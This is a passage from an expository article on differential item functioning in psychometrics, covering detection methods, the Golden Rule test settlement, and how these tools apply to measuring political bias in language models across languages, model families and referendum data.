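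The same table shows how much of the overall gap is DIF. The reference group got 70% right and the focal group 48%, a gap of 22 points. If the reference group had the focal group's mix of low, middle and high scorers, it would have got 63.3% right. That leaves a gap of 15.3 points between pupils with equal scores. The other 6.7 points come from the groups' different scores on the whole test. This method is called standardization. Dorans and Holland write that ETS uses the Mantel-Haenszel method to detect DIF and standardization to describe it.

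A total score is an imperfect measure of the trait, so these methods can make mistakes when one group is much stronger. Because of regression to the mean, a pupil from the stronger group who scores 20 is probably slightly more able than a pupil from the weaker group with the same score. A fair item can then appear to favour the stronger group, especially on a short test. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) examines when matching on scores gives the same result as comparing the groups' curves.

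### Logistic regression and item response models

With logistic regression, analysts can look for both kinds of DIF at once. Let $S$ be a test taker's total score, and $G$ be 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The model is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 SG$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures how strongly the score predicts a correct answer. The group term, $\beta_2$, shifts the focal group's curve, and the interaction term, $\beta_3$, changes its steepness. The DIF is uniform if $\beta_3$ is zero and $\beta_2$ is not, and non-uniform if $\beta_3$ is not zero.

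If we replace the score with the trait from the table of curves, the item with uniform DIF has $\beta_2 = -0.5$ and $\beta_3 = 0$, which corresponds to −1.2 on the ETS scale. The non-uniform item has $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = -0.5$. If both groups' trait values are spread evenly around zero, the Mantel-Haenszel method will detect little DIF in the non-uniform item, because the low scorers' advantage cancels the high scorers' disadvantage.

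To test for DIF, analysts fit the model with and without the last two terms. They then double the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of how well each version fits the data. If the result exceeds 5.99, the item shows DIF at the 5% level. About five in every 100 fair items will exceed this threshold by chance, which is one reason to require a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance.

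The other approach estimates the trait and the item curves together. The analyst chooses some anchor items, assumes that they have the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups, and lets the groups differ in their average trait. For each remaining item, the analyst fits one model in which both groups share a curve and another in which each has its own:

$$G^2 = 2\,(\ln L_{\text{separate}} - \ln L_{\text{shared}})$$

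Separate curves add two parameters, so the threshold is again 5.99. This approach doesn't treat the total score as the trait itself, but it requires the model to fit the data and the anchors to be fair.

All three methods also need many test takers. Maeda and Lu (2025) write in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* that a DIF analysis needs hundreds or even thousands from each group for every item.

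### Choosing the anchors

Analysts judge each item against the total score or a set of anchor items, and a biased item affects that standard. To reduce this problem, they purify the anchors by testing every item, recalculating the scale without those that show the most DIF, and testing every item again. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, calls this criterion refinement. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used three rounds of it in a study of language models.

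Take a test with five items, and suppose we estimate their difficulties separately for each group, setting each group's average trait to zero.

| Item | Difficulty, reference | Difficulty, focal | Difference | DIF, all five as anchors | DIF, items 1 to 4 as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0 |
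| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Every item looks harder for the focal group. If we use all five items as anchors, we attribute their average difference in difficulty, 0.56, to a difference in the trait. Item 5 then appears to be 0.64 too hard for the focal group, and the other four appear slightly too easy. When we remove item 5 from the anchors, the average falls to 0.4, and we conclude that the focal group has 0.4 less of the trait, that item 5 is 0.8 too hard for it, and that the other four items are fair.

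Purification works here because most of the items are fair. Suppose instead that three of the five items are 0.8 too hard for the focal group, so that the differences are 0.4, 0.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2. The two fair items are furthest from the average of 0.88, so we would remove them, use the three unfair ones as anchors, and report that the focal group has 1.2 less of the trait. The fair items would then appear to favour the focal group.

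### Why DIF is only relative

If all five items are unfair by the same amount, no DIF method can detect it, because a constant can move between DIF and impact. When every item is $c$ harder for the focal group, the log-odds of a correct answer are

$$a_i\,[\theta - (d_i + c)] = a_i\,[(\theta - c) - d_i]$$

The right side describes fair items taken by a group that has less of the trait. DIF statistics therefore show only whether an item is less fair than the others on the test.

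This matters for the seven-item questionnaire on open-minded thinking, which had five items about revising beliefs. If all five were unfair to religious people, purification could have kept them as anchors and flagged the other two.

Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, make the same objection to using DIF methods on occupational exams. They argue that removing the most unusual items makes a test more uniform but doesn't prove that the remaining items are fair. To check the test as a whole, an analyst would need an independent, unbiased measure of the same ability, and few licensing exams have one.

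Item selection can even increase the bias. Shapiro and colleagues imagine a test in which 80 items measure only the intended ability and 20 also favour one group. Test makers usually prefer items that correlate strongly with the total score, which here reflects both the ability and the bias. The 20 biased items have the highest correlations, so the test makers will choose more like them for the next edition. *Item discrimination* (1988) describes a similar problem with unusually steep items, whose high discrimination may come from a second, unwanted trait, such as skill at taking tests.

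### The Golden Rule settlement

Shapiro and two colleagues had a stake in the dispute. Shapiro advised the Golden Rule Insurance Company in a lawsuit about a licensing exam, and the two colleagues were partners in the law firm that represented the company.

In October 1975, Illinois introduced a new exam for insurance agents, developed by ETS. According to J. Patrick Rooney, chief executive of the Golden Rule Insurance Company, only about 31% of candidates passed at first, compared with 60 to 70% on the old exam, and the rate for Black candidates was lower still. Golden Rule and five people who had failed the exam sued ETS and the state in 1976, as Tesh (1990) recounts in *Conceptualizations of test bias and adverse impact*. ETS soon made the exam easier to pass, but the racial gap remained. In 1985, after the two sides had settled, the first full figures showed that 83% of white candidates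 and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. For accident and health insurance, the rates were 74% and 41%.

The settlement of November 1984 required ETS to prefer questions that at least 40% of Black candidates and at least 40% of white candidates answered correctly, and on which the two groups' rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. Within each subject area, ETS had to use these questions first, starting with those that had the smallest differences, and could use others only when these ran out. The 40% and 15-point limits both allowed for sampling error. Shapiro and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 candidates, 100 of them Black, a question could pass with a difference of about 20 points.

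ETS paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. Its lawyer told Education Week that concluding from different results that a test was biased was "an unwarranted inferential leap" (Toch, 1984, *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*). Shapiro replied that if two questions cover the same content and are equally difficult, there is no good reason to use the one with the larger racial gap.

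The rule used the raw difference between the groups, which combines impact and DIF. To see what it favours, suppose everyone in group 1 has a trait value of 0.5 and everyone in group 2 has a trait value of −0.5.

| Item | Group 1 correct | Group 2 correct | Difference | Has DIF? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much easier for group 2 at equal ability | 62% | 62% | 0 points | Yes, large |
| Very easy ($d = -3$, $a = 1$) | 97% | 92% | 5 points | No |
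| Discriminates poorly ($d = -1$, $a = 0.3$) | 61% | 54% | 7 points | No |
| Medium difficulty ($d = 0$, $a = 1$) | 62% | 38% | 24 points | No |

A test maker who followed the Golden Rule procedure would choose these items in the order shown. The first item is unfair to group 1, the next two are weak measures of ability, and the best item fails both limits. A test made only of items like the first would show no gap between two groups that really differ.

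An auditor's selection of questions can hide a model's political lean in the same way, because any model will look neutral if the auditor keeps only the questions where it scored equally well for the left and the right.

The psychometricians Linn and Drasgow applied the rule to the SAT in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987). They concluded that it failed to detect biased questions and could make tests less reliable and less valid. Tesh reports that only 25 of the 85 verbal questions they examined met both limits. Many of the rejected questions were hard for everyone and showed little racial difference, so removing them could widen the average racial gap.

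Gary Marco of ETS simulated SAT tests that followed the rule while keeping the usual mix of content. The reliability of the verbal test fell from 0.89 to 0.82 for Black candidates and from 0.90 to 0.85 for white candidates. The mathematics test was almost unaffected. Tesh also applied the rule to four school tests that 1,807 pupils in Georgia had taken. The racial gap in average scores shrank, but the tests became easier, less reliable and worse at predicting later results. Tesh found no consistent reduction in bias.

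The Illinois exam itself may have fared better. Shapiro and colleagues compared pass rates in 1985, before the new tests, with those in 1987. After controlling for education, they found a significant increase for Black candidates and no significant change for white candidates. The questions correlated with total scores about as well as before. But different people took the exam in the two years, so the rule may not have caused the increase. In their 1986 life insurance data, the average racial difference per question was modestly smaller on the three new forms with published figures (8.9 points) than on the six older forms (10.7 points).

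The rule probably did less damage in Illinois because it excluded fewer questions. ETS estimated that the "overwhelming majority" of questions on that exam already met the limits, whereas Marco found that only 15% of SAT questions did. Even so, ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, said in 1987 that agreeing to the settlement had been a mistake. That year, ETS began using DIF analysis on its insurance exams in other states.

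Tesh describes a compromise suggested by the psychologist Lloyd Bond, who opposed fixed limits but thought test makers could consider group differences when choosing between questions that measured the subject equally well. This keeps Shapiro's argument about fairness but requires evidence that the questions are equally good.

### What a flagged question may be measuring

Comparing people with equal scores avoids the main fault of the Golden Rule procedure, but a question with DIF isn't necessarily unfair. Maeda and Lu studied 42,180 English and mathematics questions for American pupils in grades 3 to 11. Although test writers had already tried to remove anything that would favour one group for irrelevant reasons, 3.3% of the questions showed at least intermediate DIF in favour of girls and 2.7% in favour of boys.

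Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict each question's DIF from its text, then used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. They did this for eight pairs of groups. The models explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and white pupils, for whom they had the least data.

| Comparison | Words linked to DIF in favour of the first group | Words linked to DIF in favour of the second group |
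|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | narrator, summarize, feelings, evidence | growth, decay, rounded, nearest |
| Asian and white pupils | spelling, punctuated, capitalization | read, consider, Karen |
| Black and white pupils | multiplication, quotient, decimal | Aaron, John, clock, kilograms |

Many of these words refer to things the tests were supposed to cover, such as summaries and spelling in English and rounding in mathematics. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may be better at writing than boys with the same overall score. If so, the DIF reflects a real difference in one part of the subject.

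The mix of questions on a test can affect which ones an analyst flags. Suppose girls and boys read equally well but girls score 8 points higher on writing questions. On a test with 30 reading and 10 writing questions, the girls' average advantage is 2 points. Relative to that average, they are 6 points ahead on writing and 2 points behind on reading. An analyst who flags differences of at least 5 points will flag the writing questions for favouring girls. With 10 reading and 30 writing questions, the average advantage is 6 points, so relative to the average, girls are 2 points ahead on writing and 6 points behind on reading. The analyst will now flag the reading questions for favouring boys, although the pupils and their abilities haven't changed.

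Deleting the flagged questions would remove most of the writing from the first test and most of the reading from the second. Test makers therefore have to judge whether the cause of the DIF is part of what the test is meant to measure. They could reasonably keep a question that asks pupils to summarise a text, because summarising is one of the skills being tested. If a question is flagged for the name Karen, they could change the name, since the test isn't meant to measure familiarity with it, and then retest the question. They need to retest it because SHAP finds only associations between words and DIF. If pupils are reacting to the story in which Karen appears, a new name won't make the question fairer.

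## What DIF analysis can show when the test takers are language models

DIF analysis compares two groups of test takers, so an auditor can't apply it directly to a left-right score gap, which is a difference between two groups of questions. The auditor first has to find groups among the test takers, and can compare model families, languages, or models and people.

| Groups | When two test takers are equal on the trait | What a flagged question would mean |
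|---|---|---|
| Two model families, such as Qwen and Llama | The models lean equally far on the other questions | One family's answers are further left or right than its other answers predict |
| The same models in two languages | The models lean equally far in both languages | Translation changed the answers to this question more than the answers to others |
| Models and people | The model and the person take the same position overall | Models answer this question differently from people who otherwise agree with them |

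As on human tests, a flagged question isn't necessarily a bad one. Grok could show DIF on both deportation and abortion when compared with models with the same average lean, even if the questions were perfectly worded.

### An inventory tested on partisan models

Wachter and colleagues applied item response theory directly to political lean. They wrote statements on 17 topics, such as taxation, gun rights and patriotism, and kept 105 after eight experts and peers reviewed them. One of the 105 is the double-barrelled Political Compass statement that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth.

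To get test takers with known politics, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama 3.2 model, training each further on a small set of examples to make a liberal version and a conservative version. With the two originals, this gave them six test takers. Each model responded to every statement 105 times in its own words. Another model then sorted the responses into four levels of agreement, plus a category for responses that took no side.

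The first stage of the analysis uses a two-parameter logistic model to estimate how prone each language model is to avoid taking a side, and how often each statement leads to avoidance. The second stage uses a generalized partial credit model to estimate the political lean of the remaining responses. This model extends the logistic curve to several ordered answers, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be larger for one statement than for another.

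| Share of responses that took no side | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

In the second stage, both original models scored between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the bias of off-the-shelf models because most of those studies forced the models to choose an answer.

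The avoidance rates are good evidence that a forced choice can produce political answers that a model would rarely volunteer, but weaker evidence about which way the model leans. GPT-3.5 took a side on only about eight of the 105 statements in a typical run, so its second-stage score depends on very few answers. If most of the statements it took a side on were uncontroversial, the score reveals little about how it leans on abortion or guns. An average rate also doesn't show whether a model avoids left-coded and right-coded statements equally often. Both models are now very old, so their rates are no guide to current systems.

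### Do the baselines bring the item writer back in?

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their tool measures bias relative to the fine-tuned models. Suppose the liberal version scores −2, the conservative version +2 and the original 0, halfway between them. If longer training had pushed the conservative version to +4, the halfway point would be +1, and the original model, still at 0, would look one point left of centre.

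The liberal GPT went through its training examples ten times and the conservative one five times, while the liberal Llama had 16 training examples and the conservative one 33. These may have been sensible technical choices, but the liberal and conservative versions may not have ended up equally far from the centre. Scoring between them is also an easy test to pass, since a model can lean well to the left and still be less left-wing than one trained to be liberal.

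The item writer's view also affects the analysis through the content, because Wachter and colleagues based both the training examples and the statements on the same 12-item scale of social and economic conservatism from 2013. A statement discriminates well in their analysis if the liberal and conservative model versions disagree about it, which favours statements that resemble the training examples. If the scale misrepresents conservatives, the baselines and the statements will too, and the statistical model can still fit well.

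The scoring key has 53 left-keyed and 52 right-keyed statements, so a habit of agreeing would hardly affect the result. But some statements are keyed oddly. Agreeing that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful counts as left-wing, and so does agreeing that people with higher incomes should have more comfortable access to state-funded healthcare. Item response theory can help find such mistakes. If the conservative versions agree with a left-keyed statement more than the liberal versions do, its discrimination should be negative.

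An auditor could avoid much of this circularity by calibrating the statements on responses from real Democrats and Republicans. Wachter and colleagues mention DIF detection as an advantage of item response theory but report no DIF test. With only three models in each family, they would have had little data for one.

### The same questions in another language

Even when the same model takes a test in two languages, we can't assume that its ability is equal in both. A model that is good at mathematics in English may be worse at it in Swahili. Its political leaning may also differ between the two languages.

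In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) studied this problem with ability tests. They tested about 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 questions in seven languages, on subjects from business to medicine.

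They first estimated the difficulty of every question in each language. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. Using these anchors removed any difference that affected a whole language. They then tested whether each other question was still harder or easier than in English.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with DIF relative to English | 48.3% | 31.8% |
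| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average change in difficulty, in log-odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both benchmarks, the average change corresponds to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, and to about 38 points for the flagged questions. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest rate on MGSM.

Dhar and colleagues found that difficulty rankings were more consistent across languages for science and medicine than for business, the humanities and social sciences. Political statements, which they did not test, are closer to the second group and so may shift at least as much between languages.

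### Political rankings that change with the language

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models on the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. These are the models' economic positions, where lower numbers are further left.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
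| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

All five models were left of centre on this axis in every language, but their order changed. Four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order compared with English, depending on the language and the axis. All four economic reversals in Spanish involved Mistral Large, which was furthest right in English and furthest left in Spanish.

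Some of the reversals mean little. On the social axis in English, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart, so their order could easily change from one run to the next. Mistral Large's economic score shifted by 1.7 points in Spanish, much more than its standard deviation of 0.24 between runs. But the shift fell to 1.2 points with an independent machine translation and was no longer robust to the choice of statements. Most of the other clear shifts persisted with the new translations.

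Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared scores on matching statements in English and Spanish. They did not fit a latent-variable model, so they did not test for DIF, and we can't tell from their results whether a model's lean changed or particular statements changed meaning. The five economic statements that moved most, out of 18, accounted for 57% of the total movement between the two languages. This suggests the movement was uneven, although the five largest changes will almost always account for more than their share.

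They also checked the Spanish statements for changes in meaning before looking at any answers, and found ten statements with such changes. Leaving out those statements didn't reverse any of the clear shifts between English and Spanish, so obvious translation errors can't be the whole explanation.

Other evidence suggests that language matters much less. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports almost no differences between answers in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The study used 239 statements from voting advice applications and six models that had passed a robustness test. The different questions and stricter choice of models may explain why its findings differ from the Political Compass results.

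In the same study, training models towards a political position using only English examples moved their answers by almost the same amount in all five languages. An auditor looking for DIF between languages would miss this shift because it is nearly equal across them.

### Rebuilding benchmarks after testing for family differences

In a September 2026 study, Zheng and Yang tested for DIF between five families of open models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They used thousands of models' answers to five ability benchmarks. After adjusting for each model's pattern of abilities, they looked for questions on which some families still did better than others.

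Zheng and Yang then rebuilt each benchmark from the half of its questions with the least DIF, keeping the original mix of topics and difficulty. To avoid testing the new version on the models used to create it, they split the models by the account that had published them. They used the models from half of the accounts to choose the questions and rescored the models from the other half. For comparison, they also made 1,000 random selections of questions with the same length and mix.

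The overall rankings changed little, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 between the full and rebuilt versions. But many pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places.

| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed, low-DIF questions | Close pairs reversed, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
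| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On WinoGrande, removing the questions with the most DIF made no more difference than removing questions at random. On the other four benchmarks it made a clear difference, but no model family gained consistently. Close pairs of models within a single family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often than when random questions were removed, so differences between families explain only part of the effect.

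The size of the effect also depends on the statistical method. When Zheng and Yang replaced their approximation with a more direct item response model, the excess over random questions on these four benchmarks fell from 17–29 to 8–23 points.

Two language models compared 250 of the flagged questions with 250 similar questions that had little DIF, to look for what the flagged ones had in common. The models were not told which questions had been flagged. Neither subject matter nor any other feature checked reliably separated the two sets. An auditor might therefore read a flagged political statement carefully and still not know what, if anything, was wrong with it.

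If political questions behave like ability questions, small differences between models in a bias audit are unreliable too. A different selection of questions could easily change the order of the top four models in Anthropic's first even-handedness comparison. Llama 4 was so far behind that its position would probably not change.

### Comparing models with people

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used people as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. One of their two tests was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 school students had taken. Six chatbots took it 20 times each. For each question, they matched students and chatbots on their scores on the other questions. They removed students whose scores were outside the chatbots' range.

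The students answered 71% of the questions correctly on average and the chatbots 76%, but the differences on some questions were much larger. On question 16, 43% of students and 92% of chatbot runs were correct. On question 22, 66% of students and 24% of chatbot runs were correct. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 questions, and logistic regression flagged 10. When a method flags most of the questions on a test, the total score is a poor standard for judging any single question.

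In a political audit, the researchers' method would compare a model with people who take the same position overall. If the model is far to the left, most of these people will be too. The auditor might find that the model agrees with them about taxes but is more favourable to free trade. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the model leans left, because the matching has already removed any overall left-right difference between the model and the people.

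The comparison also requires the questionnaire to measure the same thing in models and people, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) suggests checking for it with confirmatory factor analysis. This method estimates how strongly each item reflects the trait and what answer to expect at a given trait level. It then compares these estimates between the groups.

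Questionnaires written for people often fail such checks when models take them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models given a standard personality test tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, unlike the models in Braun's legal tasks. Their answers didn't group into the five traits that the test measures in people, even where the usual measure of internal consistency looked acceptable.

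Results vary by questionnaire. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether models' answers to workplace questionnaires have the same structure as people's. They did for questions about work performance. For questions about engagement at work, the average similarity was 0.86 out of 1, but random answers would have scored 0.76. Only 27 of the 37 models did significantly better than chance.

Models may also differ mainly in something other than politics. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires, and reports that the models differ mainly along one dimension. If a political questionnaire partly measures this dimension, two models with the same total score may have different politics.

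### Too few test takers

A typical political audit covers between five and 25 models, far too few for a DIF analysis. Running each model many times doesn't solve the problem. Wachter and colleagues, for example, followed a rule that the sample should be at least five times the number of items, and counted 105 runs of each of six models as a sample of 630.

But runs of the same model can be nearly identical, so the correction for interviewing several people from one village applies here as well. If the correlation between runs of the same model is 0.9, the effective sample size is

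$$\frac{630}{1 + 104 \times 0.9} \approx 7$$

The same correction also reduces the 120 chatbot runs in the chemistry study to about seven. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen students and repeating the analysis 50 times. The check is sensible, but the students were all different people, so it can't show how often near-identical runs produce false alarms. The researchers could measure that by choosing six students at random and copying each one's answers 20 times.

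Auditors could get more test takers from the thousands of open models online, but many of these are modified copies of the same few originals. Zheng and Yang therefore limited how many models they took from each account.

Even without copies, the estimates can be poor. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and question statistics when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. Political audits often have both problems, since they test few models and many of the leading ones cluster on the left.

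### Can models stand in for people?

An auditor who lacks human test takers might ask a model to play them. For example, the model could answer a questionnaire as 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, and the auditor could then test the items for DIF between the two parties.

*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* applied a similar method to a depression questionnaire. Four models answered as men and women with different backgrounds. Some items showed DIF between the simulated men and women, but the patterns differed from those in human data. The researchers suspected that these results owed more to chance variation between samples than to the wording of the items. An auditor who relied on these simulations could have rewritten items that work well for people and kept ones that don't.

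Simulated people also vary too little. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that a model with a persona gives the expected answer for that type of person much more consistently than real people do. A simulated Republican might therefore give the typical Republican answer to almost every question, which would hide the within-party disagreement that a DIF analysis needs.

In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), simulated answers to two questionnaires about computers and mobile devices varied only 64 to 75% as much as human answers. Adding relevant details to the personas increased how often they chose the lowest answer to about 1.3%, still less than a tenth of the human rate. Yet internal consistency was around 0.94, close to the human figure, so an auditor who checked only internal consistency would have missed these differences.

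According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), difficulty estimates also become unreliable when simulated test takers are too similar, especially for easy questions that nearly all of them get right. The estimated order of difficulty is often roughly right, so simulations may help auditors discard obviously unsuitable questions before a pretest, but they can't replace the pretest.

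### A tilt that all items share

With enough different models, DIF analysis can identify questions that one model family answers unusually or that change in translation. It can also show when the ranking of two models with similar scores depends on a few such questions.

Suppose the question writer's wording moves every model's answer to every question 20 points to the left. An auditor who compares two model families will find no DIF, because both have moved by the same amount. If the Spanish translation removes the tilt from every question, all the Spanish answers will be 20 points further right than the English ones. An auditor who relies on anchor questions will then attribute the difference to the models' lean in Spanish. If the wording affects models but not people, matching models to people by their overall position will hide the tilt in the same way.

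A real lean in the models would leave the same pattern as a slant in the questions, so a DIF analysis couldn't show how much of the left-of-centre result shared by the six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study comes from each.

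## What remains of the measured lean when the questions change

DIF analysis can't detect a slant that runs through a whole set of questions, but questions that someone else wrote for another purpose may not share that slant. If models still lean left on those, the lean is less likely to come from how the original questions were written or chosen. Several researchers have therefore compared models' answers to political quizzes with their answers to academic surveys, referendums, parliamentary motions and requests for writing help.

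### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referendums

Barmettler took the first set of questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application. Before the 2023 election, 184 of the politicians who won seats in the lower house of parliament had answered its questions. Barmettler kept the 67 questions about policy, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and dropped eight about dividing a budget. The 66 models had to answer "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no".

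All 66 were close together on a map built from the politicians' answers, to the left of parliament's average position. The nearest parties were the Green Liberals and The Centre, so their position was not extreme. The average is also further right than the middle party, because the right-wing Swiss People's Party supplied 58 of the 184 politicians. But when Barmettler calculated the models' agreement with each party, it was generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens and lowest with the Swiss People's Party.

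The second set consisted of 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models were given the short summary from the government's official booklet and asked to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote 98% of the time, which left eight models. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations.

| Result for the eight models | Smartvote | Referendums |
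|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between party position and agreement | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 | 0 |
| Social Democrats or The Centre? | Social Democrats, by 4 points | The Centre, by 22 points |

A correlation of −1 would mean that a model's agreement falls with every step from the leftmost party to the rightmost. The +0.34 does not show that the models are right-wing, because with only six parties a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and a model that agrees most with the middle parties can score close to zero. Five of the eight models agreed most with The Centre. Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals on both sets of questions.

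The models' positions on Smartvote also did not predict which of them would vote further left in the referendums (the correlation was −0.25). Because the eight models were so close together, this is only weak evidence that their order changed, but it does not suggest that the order stayed the same.

### Scale, habit or memory?

Barmettler changed the answer scale along with the questions. On Smartvote, agreement depended on the squared distance between two answers, while a referendum vote either matched a party's recommendation or didn't. Reducing four answers to two can in principle reverse the direction of the pattern, although Barmettler argues that it cannot. Suppose a model answers "rather no" (25 on a scale from 0 to 100) to ten questions. Party A answers "rather yes" (75) to all ten, while party B answers "no" (0) to six and "yes" (100) to four. Barmettler's formula gives 75% agreement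 with A and 74% with B. If the answers are reduced to yes or no, the model agrees with A on none of the questions and with B on six.

In this example, the four-point scale helps parties that give moderate answers. In Switzerland those are the centrist parties, so switching to yes-or-no answers should, if anything, have lowered agreement with The Centre more than with the Social Democrats. Instead, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points, and The Centre became the party with the highest agreement. The change of scale probably didn't cause this shift, but it makes the size of the fall hard to interpret.

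Some models also tended to vote no. Grok voted yes in only three referendums and Mistral in eight. Barmettler classed 23 of the proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative. A model that rejected all 40 would take the conservative side 23 times and the progressive side 17 times, so it would look 15 points more right-wing than it is. The same kind of distortion occurs when a model agrees with every statement on a lopsided questionnaire.

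The habit can't explain the overall result, because the other six models voted yes on 45 to 65% of the proposals and their correlations moved too. Barmettler's test of the change gave a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight models, which occurs only if all eight move in the same direction.

It is harder to rule out that the models knew the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 in which the winning side got no more than 55%. Those 13 would be hard to predict from a summary alone. If a model votes for whichever side won, its agreement with each party is the share of referendums in which that party backed the winning side. A centrist party can expect a high share, because the side that wins over the middle usually wins the vote. Memory of the results could therefore help explain the shift, although Barmettler argues that it couldn't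 because a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with.

To test whether the models had memorized referendum results, Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in how often the models matched the results. But Command A matched six of eight later results and Llama five of eight, and with so few votes only a very large drop would be significant. Memory could account for much of GPT-5.4's centrism, but it is a poorer explanation for the models that matched only 60 to 85% of the results.

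The government wrote the referendum summaries, so the questions also had a different author. If the summaries made the government's own position sound sensible, they would have moved the models towards the centre. DeepSeek followed the government's recommendation in 89.1% of cases and The Centre's in 88.4%. Barmettler interprets this as centrism rather than deference to authority, but the two figures are too close to tell which it is.

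Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but hesitate when they face a concrete proposal with costs. But the Smartvote question about the minimum wage is already quite concrete, and the short referendum summaries contained no arguments for or against. The left lean on Smartvote did not carry over to these referendums. To find out whether memory was the reason, researchers would have to repeat the test on referendums held after all the models were released.

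### An academic survey instead of a quiz

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gave 11 models political statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass. Political scientists have used the survey for decades to compare attitudes across countries. They document how they develop its questions, which the makers of the Political Compass barely do.

Each of the 89 statements came in three versions: the original, a rewording, and a reversal that expressed the other side's view. Each version was paired with ten introductions, making 30 variations per statement. Three runs of each variation across the models produced 88,110 answers. The models could answer in their own words, and a smaller model classified each answer as agreement, disagreement, neutral or unrelated.

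For the statements from each side, Faulborn and colleagues subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement. If the results are $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{left}}$, the model's bias is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement has a $B$ of 1 for both sides and scores zero, so a tendency to agree cancels out even if one side has more statements.

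The models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left on both surveys, and changing the introduction did not move them to the right. The most biased were about halfway to the left end of the scale, while GPT-4 was near the centre. Base models, which have not had this training, scored around zero on average, but their scores were unstable. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing with one introduction and strongly right-wing with another.

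The Political Compass gave GPT-3.5 a larger left lean than the World Values Survey did, and it exaggerated the cultural lean of several other models. The two surveys gave similar results for GPT-4 and Falcon 40B. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the surveys (Kendall's tau) was 0.60 for cultural questions and 0.71 for economic ones. Switching surveys would therefore reverse the order of 11 of the 55 possible pairs of models on culture and 8 on economics.

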